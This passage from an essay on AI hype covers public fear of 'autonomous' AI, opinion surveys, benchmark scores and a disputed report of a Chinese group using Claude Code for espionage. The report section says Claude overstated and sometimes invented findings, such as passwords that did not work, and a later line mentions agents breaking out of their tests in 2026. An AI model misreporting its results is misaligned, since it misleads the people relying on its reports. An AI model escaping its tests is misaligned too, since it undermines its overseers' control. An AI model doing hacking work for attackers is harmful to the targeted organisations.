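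Moltbook illustrates how fear of independent machines could distract people from a more ordinary danger. A security team watching the site for agents plotting against humans might have overlooked the people using agents to distribute hostile instructions. The example doesn't show that any team made this mistake, and none of these papers seems to have measured what the coverage led readers to believe.

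There is better evidence that the word "autonomous" frightens people. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,702 people, that described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. In all three experiments that varied autonomy, describing the AI as autonomous increased the harm people expected from AI in general. It also made them more likely to think that the AI could feel. It did not increase their support for restrictive policies, so a frightening description may change what people say about AI without changing the policies they want.

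Fear of runaway AI doesn't seem to have displaced other concerns. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, 64% feared job losses and 56% feared becoming dependent on AI for thinking. A Chinese summary of the results, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), reports that people worried about criminal use and surveillance far more often than about AI acting on its own. The survey took place before Moltbook opened and the testing incidents of summer 2026 occurred, so opinion may have shifted.

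### A disputed espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to Anthropic, the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful, and Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work independently. Anthropic believed it was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

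According to the same report, however, people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude's share of the work depends on what counts as work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. But the attackers had also built the software that coordinated Claude. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building it the hardest part and said that people did it. If they had spent 400 hours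 on the software and Claude had then done 85 of the 100 hours of work in the attacks, its share would have been 85% of the attacks but 17% of the whole project.

Klein described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people, so the attackers gained a lot from AI even if they checked every stage. The campaign could therefore be less autonomous than readers of the headlines would think and still be more dangerous than earlier uses of AI.

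Critics mainly objected to the missing evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders can search for on their own systems. He added that the techniques were standard and that existing tools could detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant's verdict: "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know how often humans had to intervene. Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with firms and research labs.

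A CyberScoop article made the attack sound bigger than Anthropic had reported, even though the article questions the hype. It opens by describing research about a group that used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations". Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and had not found breaches at most of them.

Beaumont's point about standard techniques fits Anthropic's own report that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools rather than custom malware. Anthropic drew the more worrying conclusion that others could copy the campaign because anyone can download the tools, and it predicted that the techniques would spread. Even if they do, that won't confirm the 80–90% figure for this campaign.

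### When disbelief goes out of date

If a vendor would call its agent "autonomous" whether or not it was true, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the buyer should keep the belief they had before. People who discover that a source exaggerates may instead treat its claims as evidence of the opposite, which usually goes too far. Exposing the human spammers on Moltbook provided good evidence about Moltbook, but almost no evidence of whether an agent can process invoices.

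Exaggerated claims can end up reducing trust. In an experiment by Beggiato and Krems, which Singer and Jenness describe, 51 people read different descriptions of a car's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, and then used it in a simulator three times over six weeks. Those who read an overstated description began with high trust but ended with less than those who read an accurate or overly negative one. Because participants tried the product themselves, the result doesn't show that they would also dismiss a warning about a different product. There is little direct evidence for that wider effect.

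Outdated scepticism can spread even when nobody is reacting to hype, because accurate figures stay online after conditions change. On 16 June 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) correctly gave 4.17% as the best score on the Remote Labor Index and said it had "barely moved" from 2.5% at launch. Within three weeks, a newer model had scored about 16%. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* uses the 2.5% figure to claim that "today's AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". The page is undated and may well have been accurate when it was written, but a reader who finds it now cannot tell that the best score has since risen about sixfold.

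UNU also presents the 2.5% as a score on "the easy stuff", arguing that excluded work such as customer service is even harder to automate. The index didn't test that work, so it can't show whether it is harder. Klarna had been using an agent for most of its customer service chats since early 2024.

Such errors can lead to bad decisions. A company with 1,000 projects like those in the index would expect an agent to complete 25 of them acceptably on the old figure and about 158 on the July one. If it relied on the old figure, it might turn down a useful product, see no need for rules about which accounts employees may connect to an agent, or put off security repairs because it assumes that attackers' agents don't work.

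Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a researcher at Scale AI who contributed to the index, told Dunham that "decisions should be based on what we can see" and not on projections. That is good advice for choosing a product this week, but it works less well for a two-year staffing plan or a security budget, because by the time the plan takes effect, the evidence behind it will come from much older agents. A planner can use the current score to decide what to deploy now and still prepare for a higher one.

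### Does hype create too much fear or too little?

Some critics think inflated claims make the public too afraid of AI. Moltbook is evidence for this view, as are the experiments in which people expected more harm from an AI when it was called autonomous. Developers may also gain from dramatic warnings, because a product that seems dangerous also seems powerful. Others think the public underestimates what is coming, partly because people judge AI by disappointing everyday products. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the technology as both "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". In this second view, the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 show that a danger can be real even if it sounded like marketing.

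A survey from October 2026 helps to locate the disagreement. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared US adults with employees of Anthropic. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, all questioned in August, and reports that the two groups held similar views of what AI can do now. They differed much more about the future:

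| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| AI users who say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use it at work) | 59% |

The two groups agreed about AI's present abilities, which suggests that the public's main error lies elsewhere, although both groups could share the same mistakes. Better descriptions of today's products would probably leave most of the gap in place. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The researchers think the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories about the labour market.

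Neither group is a neutral judge. Anthropic's employees use the strongest models every day, but they work for a company that sells them, and METR's first trial showed that skilled developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves. The adults came from an online panel that people join by choice, which leaves out anyone who doesn't use the internet. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers. The employees could skip questions but couldn't answer "don't know". When the pollsters repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%, so public expectations can change within weeks.

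Other polls also find mixed feelings about AI. In *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026), more than 7,300 US adults gave AI an overall sentiment score of 42 out of 100 and expected it to help economic growth but not employment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes wide gaps between expert and public opinion on jobs, the economy and healthcare.

These results don't show how much of people's fear or confidence comes from inflated claims. People who follow AI news closely may see more exaggeration, but they may also use better products and may already have had strong opinions. To separate these causes, researchers could randomly assign people to read either a vendor's original claim or a corrected version that includes the date, the test and the amount of human help, then ask what they think agents can do now and in three years. A follow-up some months later would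 show whether the correction had made people better at judging new claims or just less willing to believe any of them.
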